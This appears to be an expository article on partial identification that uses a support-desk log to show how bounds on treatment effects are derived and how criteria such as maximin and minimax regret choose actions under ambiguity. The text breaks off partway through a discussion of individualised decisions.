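# Partial identification as a basis for cautious decisions from logged data

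## What logged decisions can and cannot show

Partial identification is an approach to statistical inference for quantities that the available data cannot determine exactly. An analyst states assumptions, works out every value of the quantity that fits both the assumptions and the data, and reports that set instead of a single estimate. Econometricians developed most of the theory. Ragnar Frisch derived bounds of this kind for the slope of a regression line in 1934, and Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, lists other early cases from sociology, statistics and epidemiology. A connected literature developed only in the 1990s, and the name came into common use about a decade later.

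The approach is relevant to machine learning because many systems learn from records of past decisions, such as a hospital's prescriptions or the advertisements a website showed each visitor. Learning a better rule from these records requires knowing how the other option would have turned out, but they contain only what happened. Designers usually build in caution by giving lower scores to actions with few records. Basing caution on a range of possible results may be sounder, since a log can mislead for other reasons too.

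Offline reinforcement learning uses logged data alone to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, for a sequence of decisions. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, contrast learning from offline data with online learning, in which the learner tries actions in the live environment and observes what follows.

Learning from human feedback means training a system on people's judgements of its outputs, most often on which of two answers a person preferred. The logged action is the answer or pair of answers the person saw, and the logged result is the person's judgement.

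### A support desk and its log

Suppose a support desk either answers each request with an automatic system (action 0) or passes it to a person (action 1). The desk's log covers 10,000 past requests. The system answered 6,000 of them and resolved 4,200, or 70%. People handled the other 4,000 and resolved 3,600, or 90%.

These records are *logged data*, meaning records of situations, the actions taken in them and the results, collected before learning starts. The rule that chose the actions, human or automatic, is the *behaviour policy*. At this desk it was the judgement of the staff who decided where to send each request. They reacted to things that nobody logged, such as an angry tone, a customer they remembered or a fault they had heard about that morning.

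A manager now wants to know whether people resolve more requests than the system does, and by how much. The difference between 90% and 70%, 20 percentage points, is not a sound answer. To see why, suppose each request has two *potential outcomes*. Y(0) is the result if the system answers the request, and Y(1) is the result if a person handles it, with 1 for resolved and 0 for unresolved. Both belong to the request whichever action the staff took, but the log records only the outcome of the action taken.

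A denotes the action and Y the logged result. The manager wants to know E[Y(1)], the share of all 10,000 requests that people would have resolved, and E[Y(0)], the share that the system would have resolved. The effect of passing a request to a person is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]. The log instead contains E[Y | A = 1], the share that people resolved among the requests that the staff chose to give them.

This set-up assumes that each case's result depends only on the action taken in that case. Kallus and Zhou, in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that the usual notation builds in this assumption. It could easily fail at a support desk, because sending every request to a person would lengthen the queue for all of them. The calculations below ignore this effect and take Y(1) to be the result at present staffing levels.

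### Why a larger log does not help

The 10,000 requests are a sample, and another 10,000 would give slightly different percentages. This uncertainty, called *sampling error*, shrinks as more data of the same kind arrive. For a proportion p among n cases, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.2 percentage points for the system's 70% and 0.9 points for the people's 90%. With a million requests in the same proportions, both margins would be about a tenth of a point. By ordinary statistical standards, sampling error is far too small to explain the manager's 20-point difference.

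The log's record is certain as a description of what happened, but it may be badly wrong as a forecast of what would happen under a new rule, because it lacks Y(1) for 6,000 requests and Y(0) for the other 4,000. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) treats this as a missing-data problem, like a survey in which some people refuse to answer. Logging more requests under the same behaviour policy would not reveal the results of the actions that the staff passed over, just as surveying more people at the same response rate would not fix nonresponse. A log of a million requests would still lack Y(1) for 600,000 of them. Filling these gaps requires another kind of data or an assumption.

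Econometricians call this an identification problem. Manski credits Tjalling Koopmans with formalising the distinction in 1949. Koopmans imagined an analyst who has unlimited data and knows the distribution of everything observable, and asked what would remain unknown. The values that remain possible form the *identified set*. If the set holds a single value, the data and assumptions determine the answer. *Partial identification* means that the set holds more than one value but still excludes some.

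The true effect can differ substantially from the 20 points in the log. Suppose that half of the requests are hard and half easy, and that staff can tell which is which and tend to pass the hard ones to people. Of the 4,000 requests that went to people, 3,000 were hard. People resolve 88% of hard requests and 96% of easy ones, which gives 2,640 + 960 = 3,600 resolutions, as in the log. The system received 2,000 hard requests and 4,000 easy ones. It resolves 30% of the hard requests and 90% of the easy ones, which gives 600 + 3,600 = 4,200 resolutions, also as in the log. But people would have resolved 92% of all the requests and the system would have resolved 60%, so the true effect is 32 points.

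Suppose instead that requests differ in how clearly the customer wrote them, and that people and the system both resolve every clear request and half of the muddled ones. Staff tend to pass the clear ones to people, who get 3,200 clear and 800 muddled requests, while the system gets 2,400 clear and 3,600 muddled. People again resolve 3,600 requests and the system 4,200, but the true effect of who answers is zero.

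Difficulty in the first story and clarity in the second are *hidden confounders*, things missing from the log that influenced both the action and the result. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula. Let u stand for the hidden fact. In any one kind of situation, the average result in the log is

E[Y | A = a] = Σ E[Y | a, u] · P(u | a),

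while the average result of imposing action a on every case is

Σ E[Y | a, u] · P(u),

with both sums running over the values of u. The formulas differ only in the weights. The log weights each kind of request by how often it occurs among those that received action a, and the manager needs it weighted by how often it occurs at all. If staff ignored u the weights would agree. Bareinboim and colleagues describe the same gap as one between seeing and doing.

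Kallus and Zhou recount a case from medicine in which observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women against coronary heart disease, and doctors increasingly prescribed it for prevention. The Women's Health Initiative then ran an observational study and a randomised trial in parallel. In the observational study, women on the therapy had 40 to 50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, investigators had to stop the hormone arm early because the incidence of the disease in that arm was dangerously high. Prescriptions later fell by 80%. One proposed explanation for the discrepancy is that women who sought out the therapy also tended to exercise and eat well. Confounding can also make logged data understate a treatment's benefit, as when doctors reserve a drug for the sickest patients.

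### Bounds with no assumption about the staff

Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, started from what the log does settle and allowed the rest to take any possible value. For action 1 the law of iterated expectations splits the unknown average into two groups of requests:

E[Y(1)] = E[Y | A = 1] · P(A = 1) + E[Y(1) | A = 0] · P(A = 0).

Three of the four numbers on the right, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.60, come from the log. The remaining one, E[Y(1) | A = 0], is the share of the system's requests that people would have resolved. The log contains no information about it, but it is a proportion, so it lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36. Setting it to 1 adds 0.60 and gives 0.96. People would therefore have resolved between 36% and 96% of all requests.

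The same steps for action 0 give a lower bound of 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, if the system would have failed on every request that went to a person, and an upper bound of 0.42 + 0.40 = 0.82. Each interval is as wide as the share of requests that received the other action, so a rarely used action has a very wide interval. Dominitz and Manski give an extreme example from election polling. Fewer than 1.4% of the people whom a pollster approached in May 2024 responded, and 54.4% of those who responded supported Donald Trump. With no assumption about those who did not respond, Trump's support lay between 0.7% and 99.4%.

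The lowest possible effect is the bottom of the first interval minus the top of the second, 0.36 − 0.82 = −0.46. The highest is the top of the first minus the bottom of the second, 0.96 − 0.42 = 0.54. So compared with leaving every request to the system, sending them all to a person could lower the resolution rate by as much as 46 percentage points or raise it by as much as 54.

This interval has width 1 whatever the percentages in the log. The width for action 1 is P(A = 0) and the width for action 0 is P(A = 1). The interval's width is the sum of these two shares, which is always 1.

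| What the log contains | Share of requests | Possible effect of a person on that request |
|---|---|---|
| System answered, resolved | 42% | 0 or −1 |
| System answered, unresolved | 18% | 0 or +1 |
| Person handled, resolved | 36% | 0 or +1 |
| Person handled, unresolved | 4% | 0 or −1 |

If the system resolved a request, a person could have resolved it too or failed. If the system failed, a person could have failed too or succeeded. The two possible effects in every row differ by exactly 1, so the bounds on the average effect do too. The negative possibilities add up to 42% + 4% = 46% and the positive ones to 18% + 36% = 54%, so the average effect lies between −46 and +54 percentage points. Because the effect could be 0 in every row, the interval always contains zero, and a log alone can never establish which of two actions is better.

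*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) proves the general version. For results between 0 and 1 and any number of actions, the interval for the difference in average results between actions 1 and 0 has width 2 − P(A = 1) − P(A = 0). If the desk had a third option, such as sending a help page, each request that received the help page would lack both Y(0) and Y(1), and the width would exceed 1. Results with no upper or lower limit, such as money lost, give no finite interval.

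Without the log, the effect could lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so an interval of width 1 halves the range. It also rules out some claims, such as that people would resolve 98% of requests. William Cochran, who with two other statisticians proposed a related worst-case calculation for survey nonresponse in 1954, later judged its values too large to be useful. His criticism is fair when the question is the sign of the effect, which the interval leaves open. But the width measures how much any sharper conclusion must depend on something other than the log.

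### When bounds are sharp

Any interval that contains the identified set is a valid bound, even the uninformative one from −1 to 1. *Sharp bounds* are the narrowest that the data and assumptions justify. Proving that an interval is sharp requires showing that each value in it could be the true value in a world that produces exactly the same data.

If people at the desk would have failed on all 6,000 requests that the system answered, and the system would have resolved all 4,000 that people handled, the log would look just as it does and the effect would be −0.46. If people would instead have resolved all 6,000 and the system would have failed on all 4,000, the log would still be the same, but the effect would be 0.54. Intermediate cases give every effect in between. Neither extreme is believable, but the log contains no evidence against them, so ruling them out is an assumption about the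 world. Proofs of sharpness under stronger assumptions work the same way. For example, *Partial Identification of Treatment Effects for Generalizability* (2016) proves sharpness by giving one case that fits the data at each end of the interval.

Valid bounds can fail to be sharp, and the failure can be hard to notice. Molinari gives an example that also applies to how long requests take to resolve. Suppose that resolution times run from 0 to 3 hours, that a third of them are missing, and that the observed ones are spread evenly over the three hours. Sharp bounds on the share of requests resolved by any single moment are simple to find. But a curve of these shares over time can stay within the bounds at every moment and still be impossible. One such curve puts only 1/9 of all requests between the first and second hour, although the observed requests alone put 2/9 there. Bounds computed one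 point at a time describe what Molinari calls an outer region, which contains the identified set and some impossible values. An outer region is safe to use and often much easier to compute, but a decision-maker who relies on it will guard against possibilities that the data already rule out.

### Actions that nobody took

Identification can fail because of hidden confounding, or because the behaviour policy never chose a particular action for some type of request. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 requests were legal complaints and company rules sent all of them to a person. The log then contains no case in which the system answered a legal complaint.

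*Overlap*, or *coverage*, is the condition that the log contains every relevant action in every kind of situation. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (Cui, 2021) requires the probability of each action to be above zero given the observed facts of the case. The legal complaints violate this condition even if the staff used no unlogged information. If there is no hidden confounding among the other 9,000 requests, the system would have resolved 70% of them, so E[Y(0)] lies between 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63 and 0.63 + 0.10 = 0.73. Another year of logs under the same rules would not narrow this ten-point range.

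If a strict rule prevents the system from ever answering legal complaints, a longer log collected under that rule will not show what would happen if it answered them. This differs from having little data. If the system had answered five legal complaints by accident, the estimate for that group would be very noisy, but a longer log would improve it. A learning program can still produce an estimate under the strict rule by extrapolating from requests that resemble legal complaints. That estimate depends on the assumption that similar requests have similar outcomes, and a small sampling error elsewhere in the log is not evidence for that assumption.

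### What further assumptions add

To narrow the interval, analysts need to assume something about the requests or the staff. A natural first assumption is *monotone response*, which means that a person would resolve every request that the system would resolve. It assumes nothing about how the staff chose. If the system resolved a request, a person would have too, so E[Y(1)] is at least the overall resolution rate of 0.42 + 0.36 = 0.78. If a person failed, the system would have too, so E[Y(0)] is at most 0.78. The effect then lies between 0 and 0.54. The lower bound of 0 comes from the assumption rather than the data. The assumption may be false, because a customer who would have accepted an instant answer may give up while waiting for a person.

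As Molinari notes, monotone response has the unusual merit of being informative even about an action that nobody took. Under this assumption, if people resolved 80% of the legal complaints, the system would have resolved at most 80%.

Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, define *monotone selection* as the assumption that cases which received a higher action have, on average, at least as good a potential outcome under every action. For the desk, this means that the requests the staff passed on were on average at least as easy as the rest, both for people and for the system. People would then have done no better on the system's requests than the 90% they achieved on their own requests, so E[Y(1)] is at most 0.90. The system would have done no worse on the people's requests than the 70% it achieved on its own, so E[Y(0)] is at least 0.70. The effect therefore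 lies between −0.46 and 0.20.

In the schooling research for which Manski and Pepper devised the assumption, that direction makes sense, because people who would earn more in any case tend to stay in education longer. At a support desk, staff seem more likely to pass on the hard requests, which would reverse the inequalities. E[Y(1)] would then lie between 0.90 and 0.96, E[Y(0)] between 0.42 and 0.70, and the effect between 0.20 and 0.54. The obvious estimate of 20 points is therefore either the most or the least that people could add, depending on which requests the staff pass on. The log fits both possibilities equally well, so someone would have to ask the staff or watch them work to find out.

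Monotone response and monotone selection are easy to confuse. Monotone response is an assumption about how the outcome of the same request differs between two actions, while monotone selection is about how outcomes differ between two groups of requests under the same action. An analyst can accept either assumption without the other. Under both, the effect lies between 0 and 0.20 if the easier requests went to people. If the harder ones did, the effect lies between 0.20 and 0.54, and monotone response does not narrow that interval.

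An *instrument* is something in the log that shifted the choice of action but has no other connection with the results. Suppose a random rota decided which of two duty leads made the choices, and each lead saw 5,000 requests. The first lead passed 20% of requests to people and the second passed 60%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that under both leads the system resolved 70% of the requests it handled and people resolved 90% of theirs. The no-assumption bounds for the system are then 0.56 to 0.76 from the first lead's requests and 0.28 to 0.88 from the second's. Because the rota made the two sets of requests alike, the system's true rate must lie in both intervals, and so in their overlap, 0.56 to 0.76. For people the intervals are 0.18 to 0.98 and 0.54 to 0.94, which overlap from 0.54 to 0.94. The effect therefore lies between −0.22 and 0.38.

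The width has fallen from 1 to 0.60 because the two leads behaved so differently. If one had passed on everything and the other nothing, the width would be zero and the rota would amount to a randomised experiment. The narrowest interval does not always contribute most to such an intersection. In one of Manski's examples, three clinicians' records put a survival probability in [0.4, 0.7], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.5, 1]. The intersection is [0.5, 0.6], and the first interval, though the narrowest, does not affect it.

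Cui gives four conditions for using an instrument. The instrument must be associated with the action, as it is when the leads differ. It must affect the result only through the action, which would fail if the stricter lead also wrote better notes for the people taking over. It must be independent of the hidden confounder, which would fail if one lead worked nights and angry customers wrote at night. Finally, every kind of request must have some chance of reaching either lead. Cui's example uses the presence of a nearby college as an instrument for the effect of education on earnings. This requires adjusting for parents' education and region, because these may affect both where a family lives and what the child later earns. If the intervals have no point in common, the instrument assumption is false, so the data can sometimes disprove it, which they cannot do for monotone selection.

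Assumptions that barely narrow the bounds on their own can narrow them considerably when combined. The second lead, who passed on more requests, ended up with 82% of all requests resolved, and the first with 74%. Combining monotone response with the rota puts the effect between 0.08 and 0.38, so the bounds now exclude zero. Manski and Pepper report a similar pattern in real wage data in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*. They used men's scores on an aptitude test as a *monotone instrument*, assuming only that men with higher scores would on average earn at least as much at any given level of schooling. This assumption narrowed the bounds very little by itself, but gave fairly tight bounds when combined with monotone response and monotone selection.

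| Assumption | System, E[Y(0)] | Person, E[Y(1)] | Effect of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 to 0.82 | 0.36 to 0.96 | −0.46 to 0.54 |
| A person never does worse (monotone response) | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.78 to 0.96 | 0 to 0.54 |
| Staff passed on easier requests (monotone selection) | 0.70 to 0.82 | 0.36 to 0.90 | −0.46 to 0.20 |
| Staff passed on harder requests (selection reversed) | 0.42 to 0.70 | 0.90 to 0.96 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
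| Random rota of two leads (instrument) | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.94 | −0.22 to 0.38 |
| Random rota and monotone response | 0.56 to 0.74 | 0.82 to 0.94 | 0.08 to 0.38 |
| No hidden confounding | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

All these figures are also subject to sampling error, which tends to make an interval estimated with instruments narrower than the true one. The analyst takes the highest of several estimated lower ends and the lowest of several estimated upper ends, and these tend to be estimates that chance has pushed inwards. Manski and Pepper warn of this bias and describe a correction.

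### The price of a narrower interval

Manski calls the trade-off in the table the *law of decreasing credibility*, meaning that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger. It is more a maxim than a law, and it does not measure how credible a given assumption is. It does give analysts a reason to report the intervals in order, from the weakest assumption to the strongest, so that readers can stop at the strongest assumption they accept.

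Most applied work starts from the assumption in the bottom row of the table, no hidden confounding. It means that, once the logged facts are taken into account, the staff's choices were as good as random. Survey researchers call this assumption *missing at random*. Dominitz and Manski find that machine learning researchers treat it as the default, and report no published work in the field that accepts weaker assumptions and a range. This seems right about how programmers fill in missing values, but it goes too far as a claim about the whole field, since Kallus and Zhou learn decision rules from such ranges.

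Donald Rubin argued in 1977 that the assumption becomes easier to believe as investigators record more background variables. Dominitz and Manski reply that there is no general reason for this, and that results can be missing at random given a few variables but not given more. Kallus and Zhou say that more detail in medical records makes the assumption more plausible, though it may never hold completely and nobody can verify it from the log. If an automatic rule had made the support desk's choices and the log held every input to that rule, nothing unlogged could have influenced them, and the assumption would hold by construction. But human staff read the messages and remember the customers, so adding ten more fields to the log may or may not capture what they reacted to.

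An analyst can also make assumptions that fall between complete ignorance and complete confidence. Dominitz and Manski favour limiting how different the unobserved cases can be. If the requests that staff passed on and those they kept would differ by at most 10 points under the same action, the effect lies between 0.10 and 0.30. The sensitivity parameter Λ similarly limits how far a hidden confounder may change the odds of an action. The log cannot supply either limit, so somebody has to defend the number chosen. If nobody can, the interval for the desk still runs from −0.46 to 0.54, and the manager needs a criterion for choosing between two actions when either might be better.

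## Choosing an action when only bounds are known

Suppose the staff who sorted the support desk's requests are leaving, so the manager must set one rule for all requests. Without any assumption about how those staff chose, the log shows only that the system's resolution rate is between 42% and 82% and people's is between 36% and 96%. We ignore sampling error and treat these bounds as exact, as they would be if the log were unlimited. Any pair of rates within the bounds could be the true one, and decision theorists call each possible pair a *state of the world*.

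According to Manski, decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a *dominated* action, meaning one that some other action at least matches in every state and beats in some. This principle is enough to choose an action when the bounds on the effect exclude zero. With the random rota and monotone response, for example, people resolve at least 8 points more than the system in every state, so every criterion below leads to sending all requests to people. With no assumptions, the effect lies between −46 and +54 points, so neither action dominates, and the criteria lead to different choices.

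### Four criteria

To use *expected value*, the manager needs a *prior*, which is a probability distribution over the states, and picks the action with the higher average. The prior has to cover the two shares missing from the log: q₁, the share of the system's requests that people would have resolved, and q₀, the share of people's requests that the system would have resolved. The two rates are

E[Y(1)] = 0.36 + 0.60 q₁ and E[Y(0)] = 0.42 + 0.40 q₀.

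A manager who thinks every value of q₁ and q₀ is equally likely expects each to be 50%. The expected rates are then 66% for people and 62% for the system, so the manager sends the requests to people. If the manager instead expects q₁ to be 40%, the expected rate for people falls to 60%, and the manager sends the requests to the system.

*Maximin*, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, means choosing the option whose worst possible value is highest. The system resolves at least 42% of requests and people resolve at least 36%, so the maximin choice is the system.

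*Regret* is the gap between the value of the best available choice and the value of the choice made. *Minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage introduced in 1951, means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the manager picks the system, the worst case is that it resolves 42% when people would have resolved 96%, a regret of 54 percentage points. If the manager picks people, the worst case is that they resolve 36% when the system would have resolved 82%, a regret of 46 percentage points. A manager using minimax regret therefore picks people, the opposite of the maximin choice.

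*Max-min gain* means choosing the option whose worst possible improvement over a named baseline is largest. Lei, Sahoo and Wager (2023), in *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*, call it a natural choice for someone who wants to improve safely on a status quo. The manager keeps the system if the baseline is to send everything to the system, because switching to people could lose 46 points, and keeps people if the baseline is to send everything to people, because switching to the system could lose 54 points. This rule keeps the baseline whenever the interval for the effect contains zero, and without assumptions the interval always contains zero. D'Adamo (2021), in *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity*, objects that somebody therefore has to choose and justify the baseline. Even a seemingly neutral baseline, such as never using the new action, builds in extreme pessimism about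 what that action can do.

If the staff could stay, the obvious baseline would be their present practice, whose value is known from the log to be 78%. Sending everything to the system could lower that rate by up to 36 points, and sending everything to people could lower it by up to 42, so max-min gain favours keeping the staff. Maximin does too, as does minimax regret, because the desk could gain at most 96 − 78 = 18 points by changing. Existing practice has a large advantage under any cautious criterion because a log always shows how well its own behaviour policy did.

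### Splitting the requests

The manager could also send a randomly chosen share δ of requests to people and the rest to the system. Let τ be the true effect of sending a request to a person instead of the system, known only to lie in [L, U], where L < 0 < U. The share of all requests resolved is then E[Y(0)] + δτ.

If τ is positive, sending everything to people would have been best. The split loses (1 − δ)τ, which is at most (1 − δ)U. If τ is negative, sending everything to the system would have been best, and the split loses −δτ, which is at most −δL. Raising δ reduces the possible loss when people are better and increases it when the system is better. The larger of the two losses is therefore smallest where they are equal:

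(1 − δ)U = −δL, which gives δ = U/(U − L) and a largest regret of −LU/(U − L).

For the desk, the share sent to people is δ = 0.54/(0.54 + 0.46) = 0.54, and the largest regret is 0.46 × 0.54, or about 25 points. With no-assumption bounds, U − L is always 1, so δ equals U.

Manski (2022) shows in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that when there are two actions and neither dominates, minimax regret always splits cases between them. Maximizing expected value never requires a split, since the manager can do at least as well by assigning every case to the action with the higher average. Maximin sometimes requires one. For example, if one action has value 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and the other action has the reverse, an even split guarantees one half, while either action alone guarantees nothing. At the desk, however, both actions can be at their worst together,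 so splitting only lowers the guaranteed rate.

| | All to the system | All to people | 54% to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected rate if q₀ and q₁ average one half | 62.0% | 66.0% | 64.2% |
| Lowest possible rate | 42.0% | 36.0% | 38.8% |
| Largest possible regret | 54.0 points | 46.0 points | 24.8 points |
| Lowest possible gain over the system | 0 | −46.0 points | −24.8 points |

Compared with sending everything to the system, the split lowers the guaranteed resolution rate by 3.2 points and cuts the largest possible regret by more than half. This depends on having many requests to split. The same calculation applies to a single decision made by lottery, with δ as a probability, but the 25 points is then only an average over draws. The regret can still be 46 or 54 points, depending on which action the manager draws.

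### The argument for regret

Manski assumes that the decision-maker has no credible prior and so cannot average over states. The next best aim is a choice that does reasonably well in every state, judged against the best result possible in that state. If nothing would have resolved more than 40% of requests, then resolving 40% was no mistake. Regret is the shortfall from that best possible result. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, concludes that a choice with small maximum regret is close to the best available in every state, and considers this a desirable property. To conclude that the manager should split the requests, we must also assume that it is acceptable to treat identical cases differently.

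A supporter of expected value would reject the first premise. People who run a support desk have opinions about how well their colleagues would handle the other requests, and a criterion that discards those opinions wastes information. The main reply comes from Higbee (2022), in *Policy Learning with New Treatments*. In most statistical problems the data eventually outweigh the prior, but when the data do not identify the answer, the prior has a substantial influence even in large samples. However long the desk's log grew, the choice would still depend on whether the manager guessed 40% or 50% for q₁.

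Without splitting, minimax regret makes the same choice as a manager whose prior is centred on the midpoint of the effect's interval, so it can seem to have a hidden prior. Both pick people whenever the midpoint is above zero, and here it is +4 points. D'Adamo notes a similar overlap with the Hurwicz criterion, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases and gives the same answer as minimax regret when the weights are equal and nothing restricts the rule. The overlap with the prior ends once splitting is possible, because a manager with that prior would send everything to people and accept a possible regret of 46 points. If the manager has evidence about q₁, say from interviews with the departing staff, it would be foolish to ignore it, and it could go into a prior or into an assumption that narrows the bounds.

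### What maximin overlooks

Lei and colleagues report Savage's complaint that maximin is extremely pessimistic. It concentrates on states in which every option does badly, where the choice often hardly matters. This pessimism can waste data, as it does with the desk's log. With no assumptions, an action's lowest possible success rate is its number of logged successes divided by all 10,000 requests. Maximin therefore compares 4,200 successes with 3,600, and those counts depend heavily on how often the staff used each action. Even if people had resolved all 4,000 of their requests, their guaranteed rate would be 40%, below the system's 42%, and maximin would still pick the system. Under minimax regret, that perfect record would raise people's share from 54% to 58%.

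If the manager uses maximin to choose a method for analyzing the log before seeing its data, the criterion gives no reason to use the log at all. In one possible state, neither people nor the system can resolve anything. Every method scores zero in that state, so maximin cannot distinguish a method that uses the log from one that ignores it. Higbee describes a related problem, which is that a manager using maximin will adopt a new treatment only if it beats the existing ones in every possible state.

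These are good reasons not to make maximin the default, but it can still be reasonable in some cases. If the desk's contract ended automatically once its resolution rate fell below 40%, the manager would have good reason to prefer the system's guaranteed 42% to the split's 38.8%. A regret-based rule does not specifically protect against falling below such a threshold.

### Axioms for maximin and for regret

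Another way to defend a criterion is to show that it follows from reasonable conditions on choice. The best-known argument of this kind supports expected value. It uses *independence*, which requires that someone who prefers option f to option g also prefers a lottery between f and a third option h to the same lottery between g and h. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) explains how the main theorems are related. If a person's preferences satisfy independence and some standard conditions, and their ranking of options does not depend on which others are available, they maximise expected value under some prior.

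Daniel Ellsberg's urn is the standard challenge to expected utility. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The first preference makes sense only if they expect fewer than 30 black balls, but the second makes sense only if they expect more than 30. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that such choices violate the *sure-thing principle*, one of the axioms from which Savage derived expected utility.

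Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler responded in 1989 with weaker axioms. Independence normally requires that mixing each of two options with a third, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one a person prefers. They required this only when the third option has the same value in every state. They also added *ambiguity aversion*, the condition that someone indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much. A person who satisfies these axioms and the standard ones behaves as if holding a set of priors, and ranks options by their lowest expected value over that set.

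This gives maximin a respectable foundation, but it does not fully justify the manager's comparison of 42% with 36%. That comparison requires the set of priors to include every prior over the identified set, and the theorem does not specify which priors the set contains. A person with only one prior also satisfies the axioms. Manski doubts such arguments more generally, because the theorems show how to interpret a pattern of choices, and the priors in them are mathematical constructs that need not match anything the person believes about the world.

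Jörg Stoye also developed axioms for regret. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives a version in which independence and ambiguity aversion both hold, but the choice between two options may depend on which other options are available. Independence and a fixed ranking, one that doesn't change with the available options, together lead to expected value, so a cautious criterion has to give up part of one of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken independence, while regret gives up the fixed ranking.

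### When another option changes the choice

A drawback of giving up a fixed ranking is that a new option can reverse the manager's preference between the existing ones. Suppose a vendor offers the desk an untested product that might resolve anything from none of the requests to all of them. If requests are not split among the options, the largest regrets are now 100 − 42 = 58 points for the system, 100 − 36 = 64 for people and 96 − 0 = 96 for the product. The manager, who preferred people to the system, now prefers the system, despite having no intention of buying the product. The preference reverses because the largest regret for each existing action is now measured against the product's possible 100%. Those regrets therefore depend only on the actions' lowest possible rates, so regret ranks them as maximin does.

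Minimax regret could let somebody manipulate the decision by adding or removing options. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option which is best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitably designed alternative. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player is indifferent between three of four actions, but strictly prefers one of them to another once the third is removed. Neither can happen under maximin.

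The problem is limited because, as *Maximin Safety* (2015) explains, adding a dominated option never changes a regret ranking. A vendor could not influence the manager with a product that was plainly worse than the system. An option can change the ranking only if it might be the best in some state. Defenders of regret can reply that such an option is relevant, since the manager might lose something by passing it up. This reply is fair if the desk could buy the product tomorrow, but much weaker if the list includes every product someone could imagine. The list of options therefore needs as careful a defence as the assumptions behind the bounds.

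Regret also depends on the scale used to measure value, because it is a difference between two values. *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (Zambrano, 2025) gives an example with three people and two options. Option a gives them incomes of 4, 6 and 5 in a good state and 2 each in a bad state, while option b gives them 3, 8 and 10 in the good state and 1 each in the bad state. An evaluator who dislikes inequality could score incomes by their geometric mean or by the average of their logarithms. These two scores always rank known distributions the same way. The largest regret is 1.28 for option a and 1.00 for option b using the geometric mean, so minimax regret picks b. It is 0.23 for a and 0.69 for b using the average logarithm, so minimax regret picks a. Maximin picks a on both scales. So before using regret, the desk's manager has to decide whether a rise from 40% to 50% is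 worth as much as a rise from 80% to 90%.

### Treating like cases differently

The 54% split sends some customers to a person and others with identical requests to the system. Few people would mind this at a support desk, but the stakes can be much higher elsewhere. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, imagines a disease called x-pox that kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. Giving everyone the same treatment would save either the whole population or nobody, while giving each treatment to half of the population would certainly save half. Manski thinks a reasonable person could defend either policy.

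The argument for splitting patients between treatments A and B is the same as the argument for diversifying an investment portfolio. Giving everyone the same treatment risks giving them all the worse one. Splitting them guarantees that some get the worse treatment but limits how many. This benefits only the population as a whole. Each patient still gets one treatment and either lives or dies, so giving others a different treatment doesn't protect that patient.

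The objection to splitting is that people in the same position should be treated the same. Manski accepts that a society might hold this view. In *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008), the result that minimax regret always splits people between treatments has exceptions for "deontological considerations", meaning duties that hold regardless of results, and for large fixed costs. One possible answer to the objection is that a lottery treats people equally because everyone faces the same chances before the draw. Whether that is enough seems to depend on the setting. Manski's 2009 paper also mentions judges who must sentence offenders without knowing which sentence best prevents reoffending. Many people would find it unjust to draw lots for prison terms, even if everyone's odds were the same.

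Manski's stronger argument is that splitting allows learning. If x-pox arrives in two waves, a random split of the first wave amounts to a randomised experiment, and everyone in the second wave can receive the treatment that worked. At the desk, random assignment likewise rules out hidden confounding in the new records, so the interval from −46 to +54 shrinks towards a single number as requests come in. Max-min gain, by contrast, keeps the baseline because the evidence is unclear, which prevents the evidence from improving. In *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity*, Manski describes this as a cost of deferring to the status quo, which can prevent a society from learning the merits of innovations.

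Learning is a good reason to randomise, but it does not justify the particular share of 54%, because the formula counts only the regret on the present batch of requests and gives no weight to what the manager learns. A desk that mainly wanted information could send 5% of requests to people at random and wait somewhat longer for a precise answer. The formula can also lead to experiments that most managers would think reckless. If the vendor's untested product is an option, the split that minimises the largest regret sends it about 29% of all requests. A short trial with a few requests would be a much more sensible way to find out whether the product works.

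### No rule is best by every criterion

Cui concludes that, under partial identification, a rule can be optimal only relative to a criterion. The rule with the best worst case usually differs from the rule with the smallest regret, and allowing lotteries changes the optimal rule again. Cui suggests asking the people affected how much risk they would accept and letting the criterion vary from person to person. For the same reason, Manski prefers to call a choice among undominated actions "reasonable" rather than optimal.

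Cui also describes a paradox, "1 + 1 < 2", about combining bounds with decisions tailored to individuals. The example has an instrument and a logged trait, such as sex, that divides a population into two equal groups. The action raises the chance of a good result by 20 points in both groups, so everyone should receive it. The analyst does not know that there is no hidden confounding.

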